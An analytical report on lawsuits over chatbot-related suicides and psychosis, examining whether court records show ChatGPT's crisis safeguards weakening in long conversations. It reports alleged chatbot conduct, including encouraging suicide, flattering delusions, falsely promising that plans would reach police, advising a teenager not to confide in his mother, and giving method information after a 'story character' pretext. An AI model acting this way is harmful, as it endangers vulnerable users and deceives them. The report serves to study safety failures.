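# Lawsuits and case records as evidence that chatbot safeguards fail in long conversations

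## What are these lawsuits, and what would it mean for length to weaken a safeguard?

Since October 2024, families, injured users and state governments in the United States have sued the makers of AI chatbots over deaths and psychological harm. Most of the suits concern either OpenAI's ChatGPT or Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters. Many plaintiffs describe months of heavy use, and some allege that the chatbot at first responded to talk of suicide with a helpline number but much later responded in ways that made matters worse. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions.

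The court records may support the conclusion that long conversations weaken safeguards. Whether they do depends on what kind of documents the records are, how much of their content any judge has tested, and exactly what "weaken" means.

### The litigation so far

In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide that February filed the first suit over a death against Character.AI and its founders, in federal court. Common Sense Media (2024), a children's advocacy group, summarized her claim as saying that they had knowingly designed and marketed a "predatory" chatbot to children. A second suit against the company had followed by mid-December, when Axios published *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

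Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Seven more suits followed in November, and on November 14 lawyers asked the California courts to manage all eight together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives the lawyers' breakdown of the eight. Two involve minors. Five include wrongful-death claims, over people aged 16 to 48, and three do not, so there were already more suits than deaths.

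In January 2026, Character.AI settled with families who had sued it, including the Florida mother. But the number of cases against OpenAI grew. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court ordered twelve of them coordinated as *In re: ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

State governments joined in June 2026, when Florida sued OpenAI. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints against the company in two days, including these eight, four private suits and a proposed class action over children's data. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception under consumer-protection law, for claiming its product was safe when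 it was harmful. A state could win on that charge without showing anything about how safeguards behave in long conversations. The eight states also share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints are not eight independent accounts. OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Oregon, the tenth state to sue, followed on November 17 with a claim for at least $2 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

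The latest count of private suits comes from a small local outlet, Focal News, whose *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), dated December 1, puts the coordinated San Francisco group at 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The total number of private suits against OpenAI is higher because some are in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes one of these, brought by the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself. Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026) covers others, which concern a mass shooting in Canada.

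These counts are weak evidence about safeguards for suicidal users because the suits make such different claims. In one of the October filings, which Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* summarizes, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. True or not, that claim doesn't show how the chatbot answers a person who says he wants to die. Only the suits that quote such messages and the replies to them can provide evidence on whether long conversations weaken these safeguards.

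### What a court has tested, and when

A lawsuit begins with a *complaint*, in which the plaintiff gives an account of what happened and argues that the defendant should be held responsible. The plaintiff's lawyers choose the facts and quotations. A complaint may contain long extracts from real chat logs, which may well be accurate, but when it is filed the defendant has not yet had a chance to dispute them or supply the messages left out between them.

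Defendants often ask the judge to dismiss a case early on. The judge then assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy. The Florida case against Character.AI got no further than this stage. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that in May 2025 the court let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, and that the case settled before the court reached their merits. Lawyers disagree on whether the judge decided that the chatbot was a "product". Mondaq's article says she left the question open, while National Law Review says she decided that it was one for the purposes of those claims. The difference matters for product liability but not for this report, since on either account she was ruling on facts that she had assumed.

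If the case survives, the defendant files an *answer*, a formal reply that admits or denies the allegations and raises defenses. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed any harm on the teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Hindustan Times. An answer is as partisan as a complaint, and the defendant is just as free to choose what to quote. The two filings are still useful together, because when both sides quote from the same chat log, each includes some of what the other left out.

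*Discovery* comes next, and it matters most for the question of length. Each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data and to testify under oath. A plaintiff might obtain complete logs, the scores that an automatic filter gave each message, or a record of which version of the model wrote which reply. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who had supervised their son in the previous five years. But what the parties learn in discovery does not automatically become public. They usually exchange it privately, often under an order that forbids them to share it, and a judge can also *seal* material that they file, which keeps it out of the public record. There are decent reasons to seal chat logs about suicide, apart from protecting commercial secrets.

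Most civil suits end in a *settlement*, a contract in which the plaintiff drops the claims in return for money or other terms. The parties commonly keep the terms confidential, and the defendant commonly admits nothing. An outsider can therefore infer that both sides preferred settling to a trial, but not whether the allegations were true. A settlement also ends discovery at whatever point it has reached.

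Other rulings in these cases concern procedure. Grouping the California suits "does not address merits", according to Mondaq. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit brought by the estate of the man in the murder-suicide because, Legal Newsline reports, its allegations differed enough from those in a parallel state case for both to continue. In the San Francisco group, lawyers were still arguing in December 2026 over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News. None of these rulings tested whether a quoted exchange is representative of the log it came from, or whether the number of messages before it made any difference.

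### How a chatbot should handle a crisis disclosure

A *crisis disclosure* is a message in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm. The *crisis response* is the chatbot's reply, which may include a helpline, an attempt to discourage harm, a refusal, or none of these. Several mechanisms contribute to this reply, and they could fail for different reasons.

The reply comes from a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that writes by continuing the text it is given. Developers then train it further on how to respond to particular topics. OpenAI says in its August 2025 post that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and use supportive language instead. It also says the models should direct users who express suicidal intent to professional help, which in the United States means the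 988 hotline. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes similar training, in which the model earns "rewards" for appropriate answers. Anthropic also begins every conversation with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that includes guidance on sensitive topics.

A *classifier* runs alongside the model. Anthropic describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations and, when triggered, brings up a banner with helplines. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training. A *moderation flag* is the score or label that a classifier attaches to a message. Around the time of the first suit, TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* described a simpler version at Character.AI, in which certain keywords would trigger a pop-up with the number of a suicide-prevention line. Axios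 reported that by December 2024 the company had also developed a separate model for teenagers.

Flags appear often in the lawsuits, so it helps to know how error-prone they must be. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of all the others (both rates are invented). It will then raise 450 correct flags and almost 10,000 false ones. The company can require a higher score before the system acts, but the system will then miss more of the 500. OpenAI has acknowledged this trade-off, and also that harmful content sometimes gets through because the classifier underestimates its severity. That kind of error can happen as easily early in a conversation as late in one.

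A long conversation is more likely to weaken some safeguard layers than others. A keyword pop-up should appear whenever certain words do, whatever came before them. But the model bases its reply on the conversation so far. So a user deep in a long exchange could, in principle, see a correct helpline pop-up beside an unsafe reply. A complaint that quotes the reply and a company's count of helpline messages might then both be accurate.

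A model's *context* is the text it can read when it writes its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each message and reply adds to the context, up to a limit that depends on the model, and that chat products may drop the oldest text to make room for the newest. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context grows. A user's early disclosure of a crisis could therefore lose its influence on a later reply in at least two ways. It may have been dropped from the context, or it may still be there but carry too little weight among thousands of other lines.

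*Memory* is a product feature that carries facts about a user from one chat thread into later ones. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* distinguishes details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep from information the system draws from past chats, and cautions that the system does not retain every detail of those chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. Before that change, a warning sign in one thread might have had no effect on the next.

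### Length, intensity and duration

People who write about these cases tend to confuse three quantities. *Conversation length* is the number of messages already exchanged in one chat thread. *Intensity* is the number of messages, or hours of use, per day. *Duration of use* is the number of weeks or months since the person first used the chatbot, in any thread.

Length can mean a long history of use, heavy use over a short period, or a single long conversation. An invented user, Nora, illustrates the difference. During her first year, she asks for a recipe every few days and opens a new thread each time. Then, during a very bad week, she writes at all hours but starts a new thread for each worry. Over the next month, she returns to a single thread every evening.

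| Period | Duration of use by the end | Intensity | Length of a typical thread by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet first year | 12 months | about 1 message a day | 4 messages |
| Bad week | just over 12 months | 200 messages a day | 10 messages |
| Month in one thread | 13 months | 20 messages a day | 600 messages |

If Nora makes a crisis disclosure during the bad week, her lawyer could later write, truthfully, that she had used the product for a year and was sending it 200 messages a day. But the model would have had at most nine earlier messages in front of it, plus whatever memory had carried over. If she makes the same disclosure at the end of the following month, she is sending a tenth as many messages a day, but the model has some 600 messages in front of it. The last column, which counts those messages, is the one that matters for whether long conversations weaken safeguards. The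 other two may matter a good deal for her health, her sleep and her dependence on the product, but those are effects on Nora rather than on the model, and they could put her at risk even if the model's safeguards worked perfectly in every reply.

Published figures seldom provide the data for the last column. Levy reports OpenAI's statement that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but that figure measures intensity. It is also an average, so a few users with very long threads would hardly change it.

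### The length effect

The claim that length weakens a safeguard can now take a definite form. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the chatbot gives an unsafe reply to a crisis disclosure that arrives after *x* earlier messages in the thread:

*r*(*x*) = P(unsafe reply | *x* earlier messages; same user, same severity of message, same model)

There is a *length effect* if *r* rises with *x*, even if not at every step. If *r* were 1% for the first hundred messages and then climbed to 4% by the six-hundredth, that would be a serious length effect, although 96% of disclosures at that point would still receive a safe reply.

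The definition doesn't specify who decides what is "unsafe". When OpenAI had clinicians score its models' responses in 2025, the clinicians agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. A company's graders and a plaintiff's expert could therefore score the same log and produce different curves.

A length effect is also different from a large number of failures. Suppose that *r* stays at 1% however long the conversation gets, so that there is no length effect. A user who makes five crisis disclosures then has about a 5% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply, if we make the simplifying assumption that replies are independent. A user who makes 300 disclosures has about a 95% chance, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, and should expect about three unsafe replies. The safeguard was no weaker at the end of the second user's conversation than at the start, but it had many more chances to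 fail. The distinction may matter very little to the family, and a product that fails 1% of the time with people who return to it hundreds of times is arguably dangerous even without a length effect. But the remedies differ. Shorter conversations would fix a length effect, but if *r* is constant, a user who spread the 300 disclosures over 300 separate conversations should still expect about three unsafe replies.

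Even a long list of bad replies therefore cannot show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. To see whether the proportion of bad replies changed, one also needs the safe replies and the position of every reply in the conversation.

It is also unclear in advance whether *r* should rise or fall as a conversation gets longer. The warning about recall in long contexts suggests that it rises. But a longer history also gives the model more information. OpenAI points out that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. A model that used its context well would become more careful as such signs accumulated, and its *r* would fall. The same model could have both tendencies, and training could strengthen either.

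The definition is demanding because it requires everything except length to stay the same. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm. The gap may partly reflect length, but it does not measure *r*, because the two tests used different prompts and different criteria. In the longer conversations, the model could lose marks for refusing too much or being overbearing with helplines, as well as for saying too much.

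The same difficulty is worse in real conversations. Over months of use, the company may replace the model behind the same product name, and a person whose condition is deteriorating will write different messages in March than they did the previous November. Either change could make the replies worse even if length had no effect. The definition depends on how the same model would have replied to the same message from the same person after less conversation, and one person's chat log can't show that. An experimenter can come closer with a replay test, which gives a model a real past conversation with more or less of its history and scores the new reply.

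## What do the suits against OpenAI allege about how long and how intensely people talked?

Many of the suits against OpenAI indicate roughly how long a person had been using ChatGPT. Public accounts of the suits rarely include the number of messages a day and almost never include the length of a single conversation, which is needed to tell whether safeguards fail as conversations get longer. The table below covers thirteen cases and omits Adam Raine's, which has a much fuller record.

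Only the rows for Jacob Irwin, Alice Carrier and Allan Brooks are based directly on a complaint. The Brooks row covers only his history of use, because outsiders have read his logs, which are better evidence for the rest. The other rows are based on other court papers, press reports or summaries by the plaintiffs' lawyers. An empty cell in those rows means that the source used doesn't include the detail, but the complaint may well include it.

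| Case | Duration of use | Intensity | Final conversation | Model | Earliest crisis response described | Latest crisis response described | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | | | hours | GPT-4o | | encouragement to die | lawyers' summary of a chat transcript |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | | | | GPT-4o | | | court papers |
| Joshua Enneking, 26 | months | | hours, on the last day | GPT-4o | told him that an imminent plan would go to police (undated) | | lawyers' summary |
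| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | | | | GPT-4o | | | court papers |
| Jacob Irwin, 30 | about 2 years | 5 to 20 messages a day, rising to 730 | | GPT-4o | | | complaint, from chat logs |
| Hannah Madden, 32 | | | | GPT-4o | | | court papers |
| Allan Brooks, 48 | about 2 years | | | GPT-4o | | | complaint |
| Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg | | | | GPT-4o | | | press reports, videos of chats |
| Gordon (*Gray v. OpenAI*) | | | | | | | court's list of cases |
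| Alice Carrier, 24 | about 20 months | | | GPT-3.5, then GPT-4o | helpline and other advice, March 2024 | no referral to other people, July 2, 2025 | complaint, from chat logs |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | nearly 3 years | occasional | | | | helped him schedule a post for after his death | family's account |
| Mariah Hill | at least several months | | | | | | lawyers' press release |
| Garrett Works | at least several months | | | | | | lawyers' press release |

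The table has 78 cells between the name and basis columns, and 53 of them are empty. Eleven of the thirteen rows have nothing on intensity. Only Shamblin's and Enneking's rows give the length of the final conversation, both in hours. No row gives the number of messages in any thread. Only Carrier's row has a crisis response at both the beginning and the end, so it is the only one in which a reader can look for a change.

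Some rows are nearly empty because their sources were not meant to document use. The Lacey, Ceccanti and Madden rows come from the motion reproduced with the court's order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). California courts coordinate suits that share questions of fact or law, so the lawyers who wrote the motion had good reason to stress what their cases had in common. They attributed all five deaths to the same sequence of delusional disorder and suicidal ideation, and their case summaries give no figures for anyone's use. They also gave Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another. A press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), a law firm that helped file the suit, gives 26. The court's order lists the Gordon case only by the plaintiff's name, Gray, and a case number.

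### Three patterns

The allegations fall into three patterns, though five of the thirteen cases offer too little to place.

- **Failure late in one thread:** one case, Shamblin's.
- **Drift across months:** six cases, those of Enneking, Irwin, Brooks, Carrier, Hill and Works.
- **Failure without unusual length:** one case, Habib's.
- **Too little to tell:** five cases, those of Lacey, Ceccanti, Madden, Adams and Soelberg, and Gordon.

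These groups are based on what the plaintiffs allege, and a complete log could show that a case belongs in a different group. Enneking could already go with Shamblin, since he too spent hours with the chatbot at the end. "Drift" here loosely covers any account in which the conversations went bad over weeks or months, whether or not the plaintiff alleges that replies to suicidal messages got worse.

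Soelberg's chats are the only ones in the unplaced group that the public can partly see. He killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued, and Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a separate suit over the same events that blames GPT-4o for intensifying his delusions. Fortune (2025) reports that he had posted several hours of video of himself scrolling through his conversations, in which the chatbot tells him that he is not mentally ill and agrees that people are conspiring against him. The suit claims that the chatbot never suggested he speak to a mental-health professional. The videos suggest that he talked to it a great deal, but he chose what to film, and viewers can't tell from the scrolling whether he used one very long thread or many of ordinary length.

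### Shamblin and Enneking: hours at the end

Zane Shamblin's parents sued in November 2025. According to *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that represents them, the complaint includes a transcript of his final, hours-long exchange with ChatGPT. The lawyers allege that the chatbot encouraged him to end his life and repeatedly asked whether it was time yet. They also allege that, before that exchange, it had drawn him away from the people close to him.

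The summary doesn't mention a helpline, so we can't tell whether one appeared in the exchange, or when. This is a serious gap because the timing could either support or weaken the claim that safeguards fail in long conversations.

Knowing only that a conversation was long doesn't tell a reader whether the safeguard weakened as it went on. To find out, someone would have to mark each disclosure and each reply in the transcript in order. If ChatGPT gave a helpline in reply to his first crisis disclosure and then stopped doing so, although he kept making disclosures just as serious, the safeguard would appear to have weakened as the conversation grew. If it gave no helpline for hours and produced one only near the end, the safeguard would have failed early and worked late, which is the reverse of a length effect, though it might also mean that his messages only then became explicit enough to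 prompt one. A lawyer could fairly present either sequence as a terrible failure in a long conversation.

Hours are also a poor measure of how much text the model has in its context. In four hours, someone who writes every minute sends 240 messages, while someone who writes every ten minutes sends 24. If Shamblin was continuing an older thread that night, the model may have had far more text in its context than those hours produced.

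Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes months of exchanges in which, the lawyers allege, ChatGPT affirmed Joshua Enneking's feeling that suicide was the only way out. It had also told him that the chat would go to the police if he disclosed detailed, imminent plans. On the day of his death in August 2025, the lawyers say, he spent hours supplying such details in the hope that someone would come, but nobody did.

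His lawyers say this happened because there was no system of human review. If so, the length of the conversation had nothing to do with this failure, since no help would have come after the first message either. In the Carrier case, the same lawyers argue that OpenAI could pass worrying conversations to human reviewers and failed to do so. Length might then have mattered if an automatic classifier missed something in a long chat that it would have caught in a short one, but the summary of Enneking's case contains no such claim. The false promise of help is a separate failure, and the summary does not show how far into any conversation ChatGPT made it.

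### Irwin: 1,927 messages in four days

Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity professional from Wisconsin, survived. Of the documents behind the table, only his complaint gives daily message counts. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025), he began using ChatGPT for work in 2023 and was sending it 10 to 20 messages a day around the end of 2024. In April 2025 he started discussing quantum physics with it, and his messages became more frequent and more personal. By May 18 he had told his mother that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light.

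He then sent 467 messages on May 18 and 19, and 1,460 on May 21 and 22. On May 26 his mother took him to an emergency room. He spent a total of 63 days in hospital between May and August.

The complaint reproduces chat messages, and his mother gained access to the transcripts, so the counts probably come from the logs, but they aren't very consistent. The complaint puts his normal use at 5 messages a day in one passage and 10 to 20 in another, while Good Morning America reports 10 to 15. The complaint gives a total of more than 3,505 messages, including 1,927 (55%) from the four days in May. At only 10 messages a day, the first three months of 2025 would add 900 to those 1,927. The complaint also mentions 50 messages at a time when he had begun to talk about his life and feelings. If that was a daily figure and held from the start of April to May 17, it would add another 2,350 and bring the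 sum to more than 5,000. The stated total presumably covers a shorter period, which the complaint doesn't specify.

None of this casts much doubt on the burst, but the complaint does not report how many threads he used. The 1,460 messages of May 21 and 22 could all have been in one thread, or in 50 threads averaging fewer than 30 messages each.

Irwin had announced his discovery before the heaviest days of messaging, and by May 18 and 19, according to the complaint, he had not slept in days. Sleeplessness and writing a great deal are familiar signs of mania, so the burst of messages may have been partly a symptom of his condition. His lawyers would reply that ChatGPT caused the condition, and a psychiatrist's diagnosis of a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions" gives them some support. But the flattery they complain of began in April, when he was sending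 far fewer messages, so the later burst can't have caused those early replies.

One later exchange suggests that something other than thread length affected how ChatGPT talked to Irwin. According to the complaint, he returned on July 26 after about two months away, and the chatbot greeted him as "you glorious maniac" and assured him that they had really done it. His lawyers attribute this to saved memories. If this was a new thread, the old tone returned with hardly any earlier messages in it, so keeping each conversation short would not have protected him.

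Irwin's case is also a poor test of safeguards for suicidal users. The complaint's account of these months quotes no message in which he told ChatGPT he wanted to die. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT never challenged his impossible physics or suggested that he see a professional, and that it validated his delusions at least 1,298 times between May and August. Those would be grave failures, but a model could handle delusions badly and still give a helpline to everyone who mentioned suicide.

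The lawyers also attach an assessment that ChatGPT wrote of its own conduct at his mother's request. It lists failures that include missing mental-health cues and encouraging too much use. The assessment deserves very little weight, because a language model asked to explain what went wrong will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it is correct.

### Carrier: 41 disclosures over eighteen months

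Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025, and her mother sued OpenAI in June 2026. Carrier's case is the only one in the table that describes the chatbot's replies to crisis disclosures on several dates. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) follows these replies from early 2024 to the day Alice died.

| Date | Model | Reply, according to the complaint |
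|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-3.5 | advised her to call a helpline, consider therapy, make a safety plan and contact someone she trusted |
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | encouraged her to seek human connection |
| June 1, 2025 | GPT-4o | offered to be the person who kept her company |
| Summer 2025, undated | GPT-4o | suggested a crisis line, then took her side when she objected to such lines |
| July 1, 2025, evening | GPT-4o | gave a crisis number, told her to reach out to someone and invited her to keep talking |
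| July 2, 2025 | GPT-4o | did not direct her to other people |

ChatGPT's replies may have become less safe over time, but the decline was uneven. Within a short period, it gave her safe replies, unsafe ones and some that were both. It was still giving her a crisis number on the evening before she died. At some point it told her that it would not help her die, which her lawyers call a lie because they believe its other replies did help her die. When she wrote that there was no other way out, it replied that it would probably feel the same in her position.

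The exchange about crisis lines suggests how a safeguard might fail. According to the complaint, ChatGPT rightly suggested a crisis line, but when Carrier replied that such lines were useless, it dropped the suggestion and began to criticize them itself. A model that gives up after one objection might do so in the third message of a conversation as easily as in the three-hundredth. Longer conversations would then produce more failures because users would have more occasions to object.

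Her lawyers argue that ChatGPT responded appropriately through 2024, until OpenAI's updates to the model changed its behavior. The dates partly support this. But GPT-4o became her default model in May 2024 and was still steering her toward other people the following January, so the switch from GPT-3.5 can't be the whole explanation. A later update to GPT-4o could have caused the change. So could the memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 and which she left on, or her own worsening state, since her messages in the summer of 2025 were more desperate than those of a year earlier.

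The complaint contains little evidence of a long thread. ChatGPT automatically titled individual chats about suicide, which suggests that she had more than one thread. The last exchange began at 3:58 p.m. on July 2, but the complaint doesn't make clear whether she opened a new thread for it or how many messages came before.

Her lawyers stress that she expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the more cautious "more than a dozen times." The complaint describes replies to perhaps a dozen of the 41, mostly from her last five weeks. If most of the other replies date from 2024 and were safe, then the proportion of bad replies did rise in 2025. But if many of them were safe replies from the summer of 2025, the rise was smaller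 than the quotations suggest. Her lawyers concede that some replies were appropriate "on the surface," but argue that the sheer number of disclosures should have led a human being to step in. They could be right even if ChatGPT's replies were no worse at the end than at the beginning.

OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and told Reuters that the version of ChatGPT she had used was no longer available. It also said it had kept strengthening responses in sensitive situations with advice from mental-health experts.

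### The same model in the same months

Irwin, Carrier and Allan Brooks all started using ChatGPT in 2023. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025), Brooks used it as a work tool for nearly two years before it changed. All three had therefore been using it for one and a half to two years by the spring of 2025, when their conversations allegedly took a bad turn.

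The product also changed that spring, so the timing may not mean that trouble tends to begin after about two years. In their motion for coordination, the lawyers state that all eight cases concern GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025. According to the Irwin complaint, OpenAI released an enhanced memory feature that month and admitted that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic," meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. OpenAI said it had reversed the update, but Irwin's lawyers maintain that this did not undo what was happening to him.

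These cases can't separate the two explanations, because people who start at about the same time also reach the same duration of use at about the same time. A better comparison would include people who first used ChatGPT in March 2025. Long use would be a less likely cause if their conversations also went wrong in May, and a more likely one if only longer-term users' conversations did. The coordinated cases are unlikely to provide that comparison, because lawyers who want a court to coordinate their suits have a reason to group people who used the same version of a product.

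Mariah Hill and Garrett Works also allege harm that developed over months. Both are recovering from what their lawyers describe as AI-induced psychosis. In a press release of October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) attributes it to psychological manipulation by ChatGPT "over the course of several months." Hill had longed to communicate with someone who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. The release does not specify which model they used or how many messages they sent. It also does not describe ChatGPT replying to a suicidal message from either of them, so the two cases show little more than that two more people allege harm after long use.

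Of the six cases in this group, only Carrier's describes both early and late crisis responses that can be compared. Enneking's summary mentions months of suicidal conversations but doesn't give dates for the earlier replies. The others mainly allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions.

### Habib: three years of occasional use

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on April 22, 2026. *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), a report by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, gives his family's account. For nearly three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, asking about things like homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His family alleges that over the next three months ChatGPT steered him from Stoicism toward nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about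 life and death.

In this case, the family describes no nights of constant messaging or any other pattern of excessive use. The user's father speaks of "a few conversations" in three months. The case is hard to explain if very heavy use is what makes chatbots dangerous.

The case also fits poorly with the idea that trouble starts after a certain duration of use. Habib seems to have started in 2023, like Irwin, Brooks and Carrier, but his family reports nothing wrong in the spring of 2025. By their account, the trouble began when the subject of his conversations changed. A chatbot has few opportunities to say something harmful about death to a teenager who asks about camera lenses, even over many years.

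But the family and its lawyers differ on the details. In one press release, his father mentions a few conversations, while one of the lawyers refers to "months of philosophical conversations." LBCI, citing the family, reports that police investigators identified prolonged exposure to such discussions as a contributing factor. The lawyers write that ChatGPT led him into philosophy "unprompted," but the family says he asked the first question. These versions may be compatible, since a few conversations can go on for a long time and a chatbot can take a question somewhere the user never meant to go, but they leave the amount of use very uncertain.

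They leave the length of the threads even more uncertain, since nobody has said whether he kept returning to one thread or started a new one each time. His case is in the group without unusual length because nobody has alleged that his conversations were unusually long, but his logs might show that it belongs in a different group.

On March 30, at about 2:10 a.m., he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. Neither LBCI nor the press release includes ChatGPT's reply, though this is the most important exchange in the case. His parents allege that OpenAI did not notify them or the authorities. He died 23 days later. "ChatGPT had twenty-three days to warn a mother," his mother said, "but it never did." A duty to warn parents would arise with the first such message, however long the conversation had been.

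The family also alleges that on the night of his death ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear afterwards. That reply was plainly unsafe if he had told ChatGPT why he wanted the post. If he only asked how to schedule one, only their earlier conversations could have shown why he wanted it, and the failure would be that ChatGPT made too little use of them.

The lawyers expect the suit to join the San Francisco proceeding, which they say concerns the design of GPT-4o, but their release also does not identify the version Habib used in 2026. If it was a later model, his family is alleging a failure that persisted beyond the version blamed in the earlier suits.

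## How did ChatGPT's crisis responses change over Adam Raine's months of use?

Adam Raine used ChatGPT regularly for about seven months, from September 2024 until he died on April 11, 2025. His parents' suit has produced more figures about the user's conversations than any of the thirteen cases above. These figures leave little doubt that he wrote to ChatGPT more and more and that a growing share of his messages concerned suicide, but they are much weaker evidence on whether ChatGPT's replies got worse.

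The family's lawyers filed the *Complaint* (2025) in August. In October they replaced it with a *First Amended Complaint* (2025), keeping the same counts but alleging a different cause. The lawyers chose which messages to quote in both complaints. OpenAI confirmed that the published messages were accurate, according to The Independent, but objected that they lacked "full context".

### From homework to crisis

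At first Adam asked about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and California's driving rules. In late fall he began to write about loneliness and feeling nothing after his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings further. The lawyers fault ChatGPT for not suggesting a mental-health professional, though none of the messages they quote from that stage mentions suicide.

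The first quoted crisis disclosure dates from December. Adam wrote that when his anxiety was bad, he found it calming to know that he could end his life. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and had nothing to be ashamed of, and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". The quoted reply contains no helpline and no advice to talk to anyone. If the quotation is complete, the earliest known crisis response was already poor. OpenAI has described a different pattern, in which ChatGPT gives a hotline number at first and fails only after many messages.

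The lawyers allege that by January ChatGPT was giving Adam information about suicide methods, "sometimes adding perfunctory crisis resources". They quote no exchange dated between December and March 10, so readers have only their summary for those ten weeks or so.

ChatGPT's quoted responses from March are mixed. When Adam asked whether it would consider him suicidal, it told him that he was describing suicidal ideation and that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. He also sent a series of messages saying he would end his life that night. The lawyers acknowledge that ChatGPT answered each one with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", although it then carried on talking. When he asked about a method on March 21, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave crisis resources, but it answered once he claimed to be building a character for a story.

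According to the lawyers, Raine attempted suicide four times between March 22 and April 4. After the third attempt, ChatGPT warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later, it advised him not to open up to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

In April, ChatGPT again suggested medical attention after he sent photographs of injuries. Two days later, it discussed his plan for his death in admiring, literary terms. In his last days, it told him he did not owe his parents survival and offered to help him write them a letter. The lawyers date that exchange to five days before his death in one paragraph and to the early morning of April 10 in another.

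On the final night, ChatGPT answered practical questions about Adam's preparations. In their account of that night, the lawyers end ChatGPT's last reply with its claim that he wanted to die because he was tired of being strong. Fifteen pages later, they quote the same reply with a further line, in which ChatGPT asked him to talk "before you lean into anything final". This was a feeble attempt to delay him, but the first passage omits it.

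| Period | Use | Messages about self-harm | Replies described |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2024 | schoolwork, then hobbies and feelings | none quoted | sympathy, no referral |
| December | under 1 hour a day | 2 to 3 flags a week | sympathy, with no helpline in the quoted part |
| January 2025 | a few dozen messages a day | 1.6% of messages | information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources |
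| February | | | |
| March | 200 messages a day, over 3.7 to 5 hours | 11% of messages | suggestions to seek help, but also compliance and advice against confiding in his mother |
| April 1 to 11 | 300 messages a day | 17% of messages, over 20 flags a week | medical advice, but also approval of his plan and practical help |

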